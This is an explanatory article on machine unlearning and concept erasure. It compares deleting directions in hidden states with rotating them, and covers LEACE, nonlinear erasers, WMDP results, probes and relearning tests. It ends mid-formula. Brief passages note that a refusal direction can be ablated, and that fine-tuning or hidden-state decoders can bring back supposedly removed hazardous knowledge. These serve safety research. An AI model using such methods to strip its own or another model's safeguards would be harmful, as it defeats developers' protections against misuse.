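# Rotating away versus deleting directions as ways to remove capabilities from neural networks

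## What does it mean for a capability to lie along directions in a model?

Capability removal means changing a trained neural network so that it can no longer do one particular thing but keeps its other abilities. Most of the research is called machine unlearning. It grew out of privacy regulation, and most early methods erased single records or facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning to whole fields of hazardous knowledge, such as the parts of virology that would help somebody make a weapon. Most methods edit the existing network, because training a new one on data without the unwanted material is expensive.

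Some edits meant to remove a capability delete part of the intermediate numbers that the network computes. Others rotate those numbers so that later computation no longer uses them, or train the network until its answers go wrong. A user who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which kind of edit was made, and information that is still inside the network can affect its answers again.

### Hidden states and their readers

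A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each change it. The vector at a given layer is called the hidden state or activation. It may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a way that much later work relies on. Each layer takes weighted sums of the entries of the hidden state (called reading), computes something from them, and adds the result back into the same vector (called writing). Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Some layers may do this, since Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights run roughly opposite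 to their input weights, which would clear space in the vector. A reader is any later part of the network whose weights take a component of the hidden state as input.

Suppose one prompt produces the hidden state (3, 4) and another produces (−3, 4). These states differ only along the direction (1, 0). A reader with weights (1, 0) computes 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3 for the first prompt and −3 for the second, so its output distinguishes the prompts. A reader with weights (0, 1) computes 4 for both. The vectors' lengths don't distinguish the prompts either, since both are 5.

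The interesting directions in a real model rarely line up with single coordinates, and they don't have to. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden states together with every weight matrix that touches them would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary, and a direction's effect depends on how it lines up with the weights that take it as input.

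### Features as directions, and where that picture fails

A feature is a property of the input, such as being a question or being about dogs. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent each feature as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that a hidden state's component along that direction tracks how strongly the feature is present. In 2013, for example, researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender.

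*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the substantial evidence found since then. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear classifier, which uses just a weighted sum of the hidden state, identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers had it classify stones as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board along directions, but the researchers had first tested for the wrong feature. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

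The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in some models, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish between a classifier being able to decode a feature from the hidden state and the model using that feature to produce its output. Papers often conflate the two, but decoding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it.

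Directions also overlap, because a model needs far more features than a hidden state has entries and so cannot give each one a direction at right angles to all the others. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, if at most k out of m features are active at a time, weighted sums can approximately recover every feature from a hidden state with on the order of k² log m entries. The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the number of entries. A nonlinear decoder would need fewer entries, on the order of k log(m/k), so a hidden state can contain features that no weighted sum recovers accurately.

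Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then has the hidden state (2, 1). Reading "cat" with weights (1, 0) gives 2, twice the right value, because "happy" also adds to the first coordinate. Weights of (1, −1) give the correct value, 1. The vector along which the network writes a feature and the vector that best reads it out are different, and "the direction of a feature" can mean either. Garg and colleagues show that reading works if each reading vector is nearly orthogonal to the writing vectors of the *other* features, even if the writing vectors are strongly correlated with each other. An edit along one writing vector can therefore affect other features whose writing vectors correlate with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also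 notes that directions can change across layers and languages.

All of this concerns single features, but a capability has many parts. Much of the erasure literature treats gender as one label that a researcher can attach to each text. No such label exists for competence in virology, which consists of many facts and the skill of combining them, and there is no reason to expect these parts to share a direction. Some may have no direction at all. Lee and colleagues report work in which a linear map took the hidden state for a country to that for its capital, while no such map worked from companies to their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. Relations tended to be linear only when the paired items often occurred together in the training data. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that skills in small networks trained on artificial tasks were often spread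 over many components and entangled with one another, which made it hard to remove one skill and leave the rest. So "the directions of a capability" is shorthand for a set of directions that captures a good part of it, at some layer, on some data.

### Three places where a capability can be absent

A capability can be missing from a model's outputs, hidden states or weights, and it is much easier to remove from the outputs than from the other two.

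In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that a standard method had trained to forget a set of news articles. When asked what year a television presenter hosted a stag party, the model answered 2004 instead of the correct 2005. They then trained a small decoder on the hidden states a few layers before the end, and it produced 2005. By the usual test the model had forgotten the fact, but the fact was still in the hidden state. The output layer is only one of many ways to read the hidden state, and when it does not respond to a direction, information along that direction does not show in the answer.

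The same gap appears in image classifiers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that after several unlearning methods, accuracy on the class the model was meant to forget was at or near zero, but a linear classifier could still pick out the class from the hidden states. Networks retrained without the class did not keep it separable in this way, which rules out the explanation that any decent image model would have separated it regardless.

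A capability can also lie along directions in the weights, which produce new hidden states each time the model processes an input. A run-time edit can remove the capability from the hidden state at one layer without changing the weights that produced it. Pathak and Das (2026) make this point in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* about their own run-time projection, which blocks the output without changing any parameters. Edits that do change the weights may change them very little. In small networks trained on logical formulas, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erasure often left the weights close to their old values, and that later training on unrelated formulas could restore what the network had supposedly lost.

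The surest way to keep a capability out of a model's weights is to never train the model on data that teaches it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models could still use such information when the prompt supplied it, so a capability that is absent from the weights may still be present in some hidden states. Researchers disagree about how many of the three places must be empty before a capability counts as removed.

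### Four families of edit

Projection-out, or deletion, sets the hidden state's component along chosen directions to zero or another constant. *LEACE* (2023) does this for a labelled concept such as gender and proves that no linear classifier can then predict the label better than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness.

Directional ablation applies the same deletion to a single direction, either while the model runs or permanently, by changing the weights. It suits behaviours that seem to depend on one direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) list truthfulness, sentiment and the refusal of requests among the candidates in *Beyond forgetting*.

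Rotation multiplies hidden states or weights by an orthogonal matrix. This preserves lengths and angles, and a second multiplication can undo it. *Rotation Control Unlearning* (2025) uses rotation matrices whose angle grows in proportion to a quantity the method can scale.

Gradient-based unlearning trains the model further until it fails on the unwanted material. Most versions, such as gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), compute the loss on the model's outputs. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead pushes the hidden states for that material towards a target vector, usually a random one.

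These categories overlap. For instance, Pathak and Das start with a projection, then train the last layers to produce hidden states that no longer need the projection.

### How researchers set up and check an edit

Gradient-based methods, and many of the others, need a forget set, which holds examples of what should be removed, and a retain set, which holds examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Dang and colleagues write the usual training objective as a weighted sum, a × (forget loss) + b × (retain loss), which training minimizes. The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, or when its hidden states on that set have moved to the method's target. The retain loss is low when nothing has changed on the retain set. The forget set for a capability is only ever a sample, because nobody can list every text that bears on a subject like virology. Li and colleagues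 cite evidence that unlearning methods work poorly when some of the relevant training data is missing from the forget set.

Researchers examine the model afterwards by training a probe, a small model that predicts something from the network's hidden states while the network stays fixed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the hidden state's values. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises a long-running disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers want the simplest probe, so that success reflects the hidden state rather than the probe's own learning. Others want the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates what is there. The second concern matters more when the goal is to show that information is gone, because a better probe might succeed where a linear one fails.

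Relearning tests the weights more directly. The researcher fine-tunes the unlearned model, often briefly and on a small part of the forget set, and checks whether the lost capability returns faster than a model could plausibly learn it from scratch. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tracks the hidden states during this fine-tuning and computes a recovery ratio for each direction. A ratio near 1 means that fine-tuning has fully reversed the unlearning.

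Many experiments on hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157. Li and colleagues deliberately left out the most dangerous information. They had experts write questions about knowledge that leads to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it, reasoning that a model without this knowledge would probably lack the dangerous information too.

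Guessing yields 25%. In tests by Dang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, a small model common in unlearning experiments, scored 54.4% before representation misdirection with a random target and 25.6% after it. Frontier models score much higher. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.0% on the biology questions, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity, so most unlearning results concern models that had much less capability to remove.

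Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning to combine the facts into a working plan. Some of the score also doesn't reflect knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that models could answer 405 of the biology questions, about 32%, without seeing the question text, so they set those aside, leaving a harder subset of 868. A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems, because a model only has to rank four options wrongly at one position in its output to fail a multiple-choice question. Reisizadeh and colleagues observe that a model could fail every question this way while a decoder trained on its hidden states still wrote out the answers.

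## What does deleting a direction destroy, and what does it leave?

Deleting a direction takes one subtraction. Let h be a hidden state and v a vector of length 1 along the direction. The component of h along v is the number vᵀh, a weighted sum of the entries of h with the entries of v as weights. Subtracting that much of v gives

h − v(vᵀh) = (I − vvᵀ)h = Ph.

The projection is P = I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For v = (1, 0), P replaces the first coordinate with zero and keeps the second. It turns both (3, 4), the hidden state from the earlier example, and (−3, 4) into (0, 4).

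Whatever later layers compute from (0, 4) alone is the same for both prompts. The same holds for any two hidden states that differ only along v, because P(h + cv) = Ph for every number c. P sends a whole line of inputs to a single point, so no matrix or other function can undo it. P also reduces a hidden state's squared length by (vᵀh)², here from 25 to 16.

To delete several directions at once, a researcher puts them into the columns of a matrix V and uses P = I − VVᵀ. This works only if the columns have length 1 and are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have length 1 but are not at right angles. The components of (3, 4) along them are 3 and 5, and subtracting both pieces gives (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (3, 4) = (−3, 0). The component along (1, 0) is now −3 instead of 0. Pathak and Das write their projection for several classes as a sum of this kind, so it is exact only if the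 class directions are orthogonal. The usual remedy is to find an orthogonal set of directions that spans the same space and delete those instead.

Some methods set the component to its average over many inputs rather than to zero. Every input still ends up with the same value, so this destroys the same information, but it moves hidden states less on average.

### Building the projection into the weights

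Suppose a layer writes Wx to the hidden state, where W is a weight matrix and x is the layer's input. Projecting this output at run time gives P(Wx). Since P(Wx) = (PW)x, storing W′ = PW in place of W has the same effect.

For example, let W multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 4. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) then produce the same two hidden states as before, (3, 4) and (−3, 4). W′ multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by 4, so both inputs produce (0, 4). Nobody can recover the factor of 3 from W′ alone. To keep a direction v empty throughout a transformer, the developer has to edit every matrix and constant term that writes to the hidden state, because one unedited layer could write along v again.

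Skipping a run-time projection restores the original model. The built-in edit destroys one route from the information to the output, along with the weights that formed that route, but it leaves the information in the input. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) still differ, so any part of the network that receives x directly can distinguish them.

### When every linear probe fails

So far, v was known, but for a real feature a researcher has to find it, and a poor choice leaves the feature readable. Pathak and Das delete the direction of the unwanted class's average hidden state. If that average is (3, 4), the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Deleting it moves the unwanted class's average to (0, 0) and moves another class's average from (−3, 4) to (−3.84, 2.88). A linear probe easily separates these two points.

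An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. *LEACE* tested INLP on BERT, an early language model, with 18 part-of-speech labels such as noun and verb. After 20 rounds had deleted 360 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the labels more accurately than always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

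It gets by with so few because of a theorem about averages. Write X for the hidden state of a random input and Z for its label. Under linear guardedness, no linear probe beats the best constant guess on expected loss, whichever convex loss the researcher picks. (A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, both qualify.) *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of two conditions that are much easier to check:

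- All classes have the same mean hidden state.
- Every entry of the hidden state has zero covariance with the label.

The proof that equal means defeat linear probes is short. Because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum plus a constant, its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on its loss. With probe weights A and constant b,

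E[loss(AX + b, Z)] ≥ E[loss(A·E[X | Z] + b, Z)].

If all class means equal the overall mean E[X], the prediction on the right-hand side is the constant A·E[X] + b for every input, so no linear probe does better than the best constant guess.

For the converse, suppose that no linear probe achieves lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. The gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is then zero at that guess. For each class, this gradient is a nonzero multiple of the difference between the mean input in that class and the mean of all other inputs, so every such difference must be zero.

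The link to covariance is a single line of algebra. If Zⱼ is 1 for inputs in class j and 0 for all others, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = Pr(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]),

which is zero exactly when the class mean agrees with the overall mean in entry i.

For a label with two values, a linear edit achieves guardedness if and only if it sends the direction between the two class means to zero. A label with k values has at most k − 1 independent directions of this kind, which is why deleting 17 was enough for 18 parts of speech.

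### The least disruptive deletion

Many linear maps send a given direction to zero, and *LEACE* derives the one that changes hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new states. This map usually differs from I − vvᵀ.

Suppose the class means differ only along (1, 0), both coordinates average zero over the whole dataset, and the best linear prediction of the first coordinate is half the second. The projection I − vvᵀ replaces the first coordinate with 0. Half the second coordinate is a better replacement because it is usually closer to the original value and also has no covariance with the label. The optimal edit therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). It still merges (3, 4) and (−3, 4), since both become (2, 4). The projection moves each of these states by 3, while the optimal edit moves (3, 4) by 1 and (−3, 4) by 5. The optimal edit has a smaller average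 squared change because the correlation makes states like (3, 4) more common than states like (−3, 4).

Such a projection is oblique, meaning that it moves points onto a slanted line instead of straight down onto the perpendicular axis. Guardedness only fixes which direction goes to zero, so the researcher is free to choose the line on which the points land. Earlier work had assumed that the best eraser would be perpendicular, since a perpendicular projection moves each point to the nearest point of a line, but that reasoning applies only when the line is already fixed.

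The general formula is

r(x) = x − S⁺QS(x − E[X]).

S is a whitening matrix, which rescales and decorrelates the entries of the hidden state so that the data varies equally in all directions. Q is the perpendicular projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and S⁺ reverses the whitening. In the whitened space, no coordinate helps to predict another, so the remaining coordinates can't be used to fill in the deleted ones, and a perpendicular deletion is optimal. Reversing the whitening makes the deletion slanted in the original space. The same formula is optimal for every notion of distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance.

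On a dataset of short biographies with gender and profession labels, this edit left linear classifiers no better than chance at predicting gender from BERT's hidden states. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Its bias also fell, with the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their profession dropping from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers trained a new profession classifier on the edited hidden states, however, the difference rose to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those states.

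### What survives when the means agree

Classes with equal means can still differ in every other way. Suppose half the members of class A sit at +1 along some direction and half at −1, while all members of class B sit at 0. Both means are 0, so a linear probe trained on these points does best with a weight of zero, and LEACE would leave the points where they are. But the absolute value still separates the classes perfectly, because it is 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B.

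Neural networks can easily compute absolute values. Many contain units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and adding one such unit's output for x to another's output for −x gives |x|. The next layer could therefore encode the label along a new direction, where a linear probe would detect it.

Even against linear readers, the theorem's guarantee covers only convex losses, which don't include accuracy. A linear reader can therefore still classify points better than chance. With classes of equal size, a threshold at 0.5 would classify 75% of the points correctly, since it gets all of B and half of A right.

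He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information survives deletion in practice. They used LEACE to delete attributes such as smiling from four image models' hidden states for celebrity photographs. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random image with the attribute above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On the images used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5. The theorem guarantees this result, so it is no evidence of erasure. On new images, linear probes scored 0.538–0.554, because class means estimated from a sample are slightly off. Small neural networks scored 0.863–0.903 on the same new images.

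Classifiers that look linear can recover a deleted label too. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with one class at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both classes have mean (0, 0). A classifier with four outputs, each a weighted sum whose weights point toward one corner, can identify the corner and therefore the class. The scores are linear, but converting them into probabilities or picking the largest is a nonlinear step. The paper also proves that a classifier with enough outputs can recover the label almost completely if each region of the space contains only one class.

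This cannot happen with two outputs, under the paper's assumptions. A two-output classifier applies one threshold to a weighted sum, so a probe that reads its answer can do no more than a linear probe with the same kind of threshold could do directly on the hidden state. This result doesn't cover language models, whose last layer chooses among thousands of tokens. Earlier work argued that this layer could not recover an erased concept because it is linear, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the step from scores to probabilities is not linear. The recovered information about the label was already in the hidden state, in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

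Side information, combined with the edited state, can reveal a label that even a nonlinear probe of that state misses. He and colleagues give an example with two independent coin flips, where the edited state records only whether they match. The state alone doesn't help in guessing either coin, but anyone who learns one coin can use the state to work out the other. A language model may well have that sort of side information elsewhere in the prompt.

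In a less contrived medical experiment, they took a model's hidden states for 19,237 chest X-rays and used LEACE to delete information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Hospitals might share such data for detecting a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After the deletion, the standard check on the data used to fit LEACE gave 0.5. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the better of a linear probe and a small neural network still detected tubes with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870.

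Part of that is unavoidable. He and colleagues prove that if a label is associated with a task such as diagnosis, any edit that hides the label from linear probes, both in the whole population and within each diagnosis, must also hide the diagnosis from them. Gender and profession are associated in the biographies, which may be why retraining the profession classifier brought back so much of the bias.

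LEACE also mainly hurt linear probes. A linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs dropped from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's dropped only from 0.918 to 0.897. A variant deletes the tube information within each diagnosis, so it can still be partly predicted from the diagnosis itself. This variant brought the linear probe's score back to 0.865, with about the same leakage among patients who share a diagnosis.

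### Making whole distributions match

To stop nonlinear probes, an edit has to make the classes' whole distributions match. One early idea was to compute many nonlinear functions of the hidden state and apply linear erasure to them. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this only defeats probes that take weighted sums of the chosen functions. A probe that applies further nonlinear functions to them can still succeed, just as a probe using the absolute value succeeded when the class means were equal.

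Deletion can still work if it removes enough dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which searches for the orthogonal projection that makes the classes' distributions as similar as possible. It measures the difference between distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of a very rich set of nonlinear functions and is zero only if the distributions are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best version first uses LEACE to remove the difference in class means, which the search otherwise handles poorly.

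On the biographies, nonlinear probes initially read gender from BERT's hidden states with 99.4% accuracy. Deleting 618 of the 768 dimensions reduced this to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%. Profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEACE deletes only one dimension for the same gender label, but that does not block the nonlinear probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that linear projections are poorly suited to nonlinearly encoded concepts, because strong erasure means neutralising a large part of the space.

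Akbari and colleagues replace projections with a series of small networks that rewrite the hidden states. Each network is trained to lower a measure of statistical dependence on the unwanted label while keeping dependence on the original hidden state high. Between steps, the method rearranges the output so that the next network can more easily preserve information unrelated to the label. On three datasets, this brought nonlinear probes close to chance, while the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

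When profession labels guided the erasure, removing gender from the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reduced profession accuracy only slightly, while accuracy with BERT fell more. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to better separation of the two features in more capable models. They also found that the trade-off worsens if the sample used for erasure is skewed, for instance if one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and only 20% of the sad ones. A forget set for a capability can be skewed in the same way.

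Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder network turns the hidden state into an edited one. A decoder network then receives the edited state together with the deleted label and has to reconstruct the original. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the edited state and the label,

where λ sets how much weight erasure gets. If the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the edited state has provably lost the label and nothing else.

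The proof assumes that the label is independent of everything else in the hidden state, which is false for gender and profession. It also does not show that training reaches the ideal. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only a little harm, and the results on the biographies are still much better than those of the older methods. The table shows accuracy on BERT's hidden states. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues, and since different groups trained the probes for LEOPARD, small differences mean little.

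| Method | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels (Akbari and colleagues) | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels (Akbari and colleagues) | about 56% | about 61% |
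| Encoder and decoder, without profession labels (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 74% |

The advantage held for other models, though erasure was not always as complete. With hidden states from a small Llama model, the method left profession accuracy at about 81%, but probes could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy.

The decoder also shows that these methods delete only one yes-or-no fact about each text, the person's gender. It can rebuild the original hidden state, at least approximately, from the edited state and the correct label. If it gets the other label instead, it produces the state that the same biography would have had for a person of the other gender.

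Chance-level probe accuracy is also evidence only about the kinds of probe tested. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear method from recovering a label without destroying useful information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a hidden state could contain the label in encrypted form, which no feasible probe would find.

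### What perfect erasure has to cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much of a hidden state can be preserved when a label is completely erased from it. It defines erasure as perfect when the edited state X′ and the label Z have zero mutual information, so that no probe of any kind can use X′ to improve its prediction of Z. An edit that outputs random numbers meets this definition, so the difficulty is in keeping useful information while meeting it.

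Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the hidden state that remains once the label is known. The edit sees only X, so it has no access to Z except through X. It follows that

I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z) = 0 + I(X′; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z).

If a hidden state contains 10 bits of information and its label accounts for 1 of them, perfect erasure can preserve at most 9 bits. An edit that preserves 9.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about the label.

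This is mild for a yes-or-no label like gender. The bound gets tighter as the label gets more detailed, because it then accounts for more of the hidden state. The bound is also only an upper limit, and for some data no edit can reach it, even under the paper's assumptions that the set of possible hidden states is finite and that none of them occurs in more than one class.

### Why the guarantees do not extend to a capability

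All these results require a label for every input, and a capability like competence in virology doesn't come with such labels. A researcher could label texts as virology or not and apply LEACE, but the theorem would only guarantee that linear probes cannot distinguish virology texts from others. Information about a particular virus could lie along other directions and remain readable. Labelling every relevant fact would require a list of those facts, and the number of deleted directions would grow with the list.

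The guarantees also cover only one set of hidden states, usually those at a single layer. Earlier layers still compute the feature, just as the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) still differed after the edit to W. Later layers may compute it again from nonlinear traces like the absolute value, or from other features that usually occur with it, so the feature may not be linearly guarded at the next layer.

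*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. The procedure fits an eraser for the first layer, passes the edited states to the second, fits the next eraser there, and continues to the last layer. The erasers are fitted in sequence because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers produce, so erasers fitted to the original model's states may miss part of the concept. INLP would be useless for this because it deletes so many dimensions per layer that the model's output turns into gibberish.

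The researchers scrubbed linear information about parts of speech from seven language models and measured how many bits the models then needed to predict each byte of text. Fewer bits mean better predictions. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed 0.69 bits before scrubbing and 1.73 after. Deleting the same number of random directions at each layer left it at 0.69. Pythia 6.9B went from 0.64 bits to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

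The models depended on the directions that covary with part of speech, and removing them everywhere did severe damage. Part of the damage comes from the choice of eraser. An older method that also guarantees linear guardedness, but does not adjust for correlations between features, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts and checks of whether scrubbing changes a model's behaviour in the expected way.

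Erasing at a single layer does less damage, but it is hard to predict which layers will matter. Linear probes identify parts of speech most accurately from BERT's earlier layers, yet deleting that information there barely changed BERT's predictions. Deleting it at layer 11 of 12 had the largest effect. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE separately at each of BERT's layers and found that erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a logical inference test from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at deeper layers slightly raised accuracy on average.

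Deleting one concept also makes others harder to read if they share directions with it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this by erasing a concept with LEACE and recording how much worse probes predict each of the others. They then transform the hidden states to separate the unwanted concept from the useful ones before erasing it. Across several datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 percentage points and left about the same amount of the erased concept readable.

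## What does rotating a representation change?

A rotation moves hidden states without merging any of them. It multiplies each state h by an orthogonal matrix Q, a square matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, this means that QᵀQ = I. (Strictly, a rotation also has determinant 1, which excludes mirror images. The results about information hold for mirror images too.)

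For any two states x and y,

(Qx)ᵀ(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy,

so Q preserves lengths, distances and angles. In two dimensions, a 90-degree anticlockwise turn maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). It sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4) to (−4, −3). Both states still have length 5 and are still 6 apart, whereas deleting the first coordinate sent both to (0, 4).

### Why a rotation loses no information

Multiplying by Qᵀ undoes the rotation, because Qᵀ(Qh) = h. Rotation therefore preserves the hidden state's mutual information with any other variable Z, such as a label or the answer to a question. Let X be the hidden state of a random input. By the data processing inequality, computing something from X can never add information about Z. QX is a function of X, so I(QX; Z) ≤ I(X; Z). X is also a function of QX, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(QX; Z), and the two are equal.

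Unlike encryption, a rotation also leaves the information within easy reach of a probe. If a linear probe with weights w worked on the old states, a probe with weights Qw works on the new ones:

(Qw)ᵀ(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = wᵀh.

The new probe gives the same output as the original on every input, so it has the same accuracy. A small neural network can likewise absorb Qᵀ into its first layer. Rotation also preserves whether class means are equal, so it can't create or destroy linear guardedness.

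This assumes the researcher trains a new probe on the rotated states. An old probe is another fixed reader, so its failure on those states shows only that the feature has moved.

### Why behaviour changes anyway

Before the 90-degree turn, the reader with weights (1, 0) output 3 for one prompt and −3 for the other. Now it outputs −4 for both, so whatever depended on it can no longer distinguish the prompts. A new probe on the second coordinate outputs 3 and −3, which separates them.

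The model may already have a reader for the direction the feature now lies along. The reader with weights (0, 1) used to output 4 for both prompts, and now it outputs 3 and −3. The rotation has moved the feature from the first reader to this one, which will process it as something else. The first reader's output has also changed to −4, which is the original second coordinate with its sign reversed.

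None of this happens if the engineer rotates the readers to match, as Elhage and colleagues observed. Replacing a reader's weight matrix W with WQᵀ gives WQᵀQh = Wh, so any nonlinear step that follows gets the same input as before. To keep a whole transformer unchanged, the engineer would also have to rotate everything that later layers write to the hidden state. Normalization layers divide the state by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change, but many then multiply each entry by its own learned factor. The engineer would have to fold those factors into the readers' weights first. Rotation alone therefore suppresses a capability only through a mismatch between the hidden states and their readers.

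### Directions that no reader uses

Hiding a feature from every matrix W that reads the hidden state requires a direction n with Wn = 0 for all of these matrices. Adding any multiple of n to a hidden state h then doesn't change their outputs, because W(h + cn) = Wh.

Suppose the hidden state has a third coordinate that is always zero and that no reader uses. The two prompts produce (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 4, 0). A 90-degree turn in the plane of the first and third coordinates maps (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (−x₃, x₂, x₁), so the states become (0, 4, 3) and (0, 4, −3). The readers receive (0, 4) for both prompts, just as they would if the first coordinate were deleted, so no test of the model's outputs can distinguish the two edits. Deletion leaves both prompts with the same state, (0, 4, 0), so no probe of that state could tell which prompt produced it. After the rotation, a probe on the third coordinate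 can tell perfectly, and a reader could regain the feature by learning one new weight.

Finding a blind direction is easy for one reader but hard for all of them at once. A reader matrix with r independent rows is blind in d − r of the hidden state's d dimensions, which is most of them when r is small. Many such readers together can still cover every dimension, leaving no direction that is blind for all of them. The blind direction also has to be empty, because rotation exchanges the contents of two directions and would make anything stored in the blind one readable. A model with more features than dimensions may have little empty space.

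An exact rotation isn't the only way to get this mismatch. Training can turn hidden states away from their readers too.

### Rotating by an angle and rotating to an angle

Steering adjusts a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states while it runs. In several steering methods, these edits are described as rotations, but some of them destroy information because they rotate the hidden states of different inputs by different amounts until a difference between them disappears.

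Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, choose a plane with two perpendicular unit vectors b₁ and b₂. The first is the feature's direction, which they estimate from the difference between two groups' average hidden states. Let p be the part of h that lies in this plane. Rotation *by* an angle φ turns p and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = (h − p) + R(φ)p,

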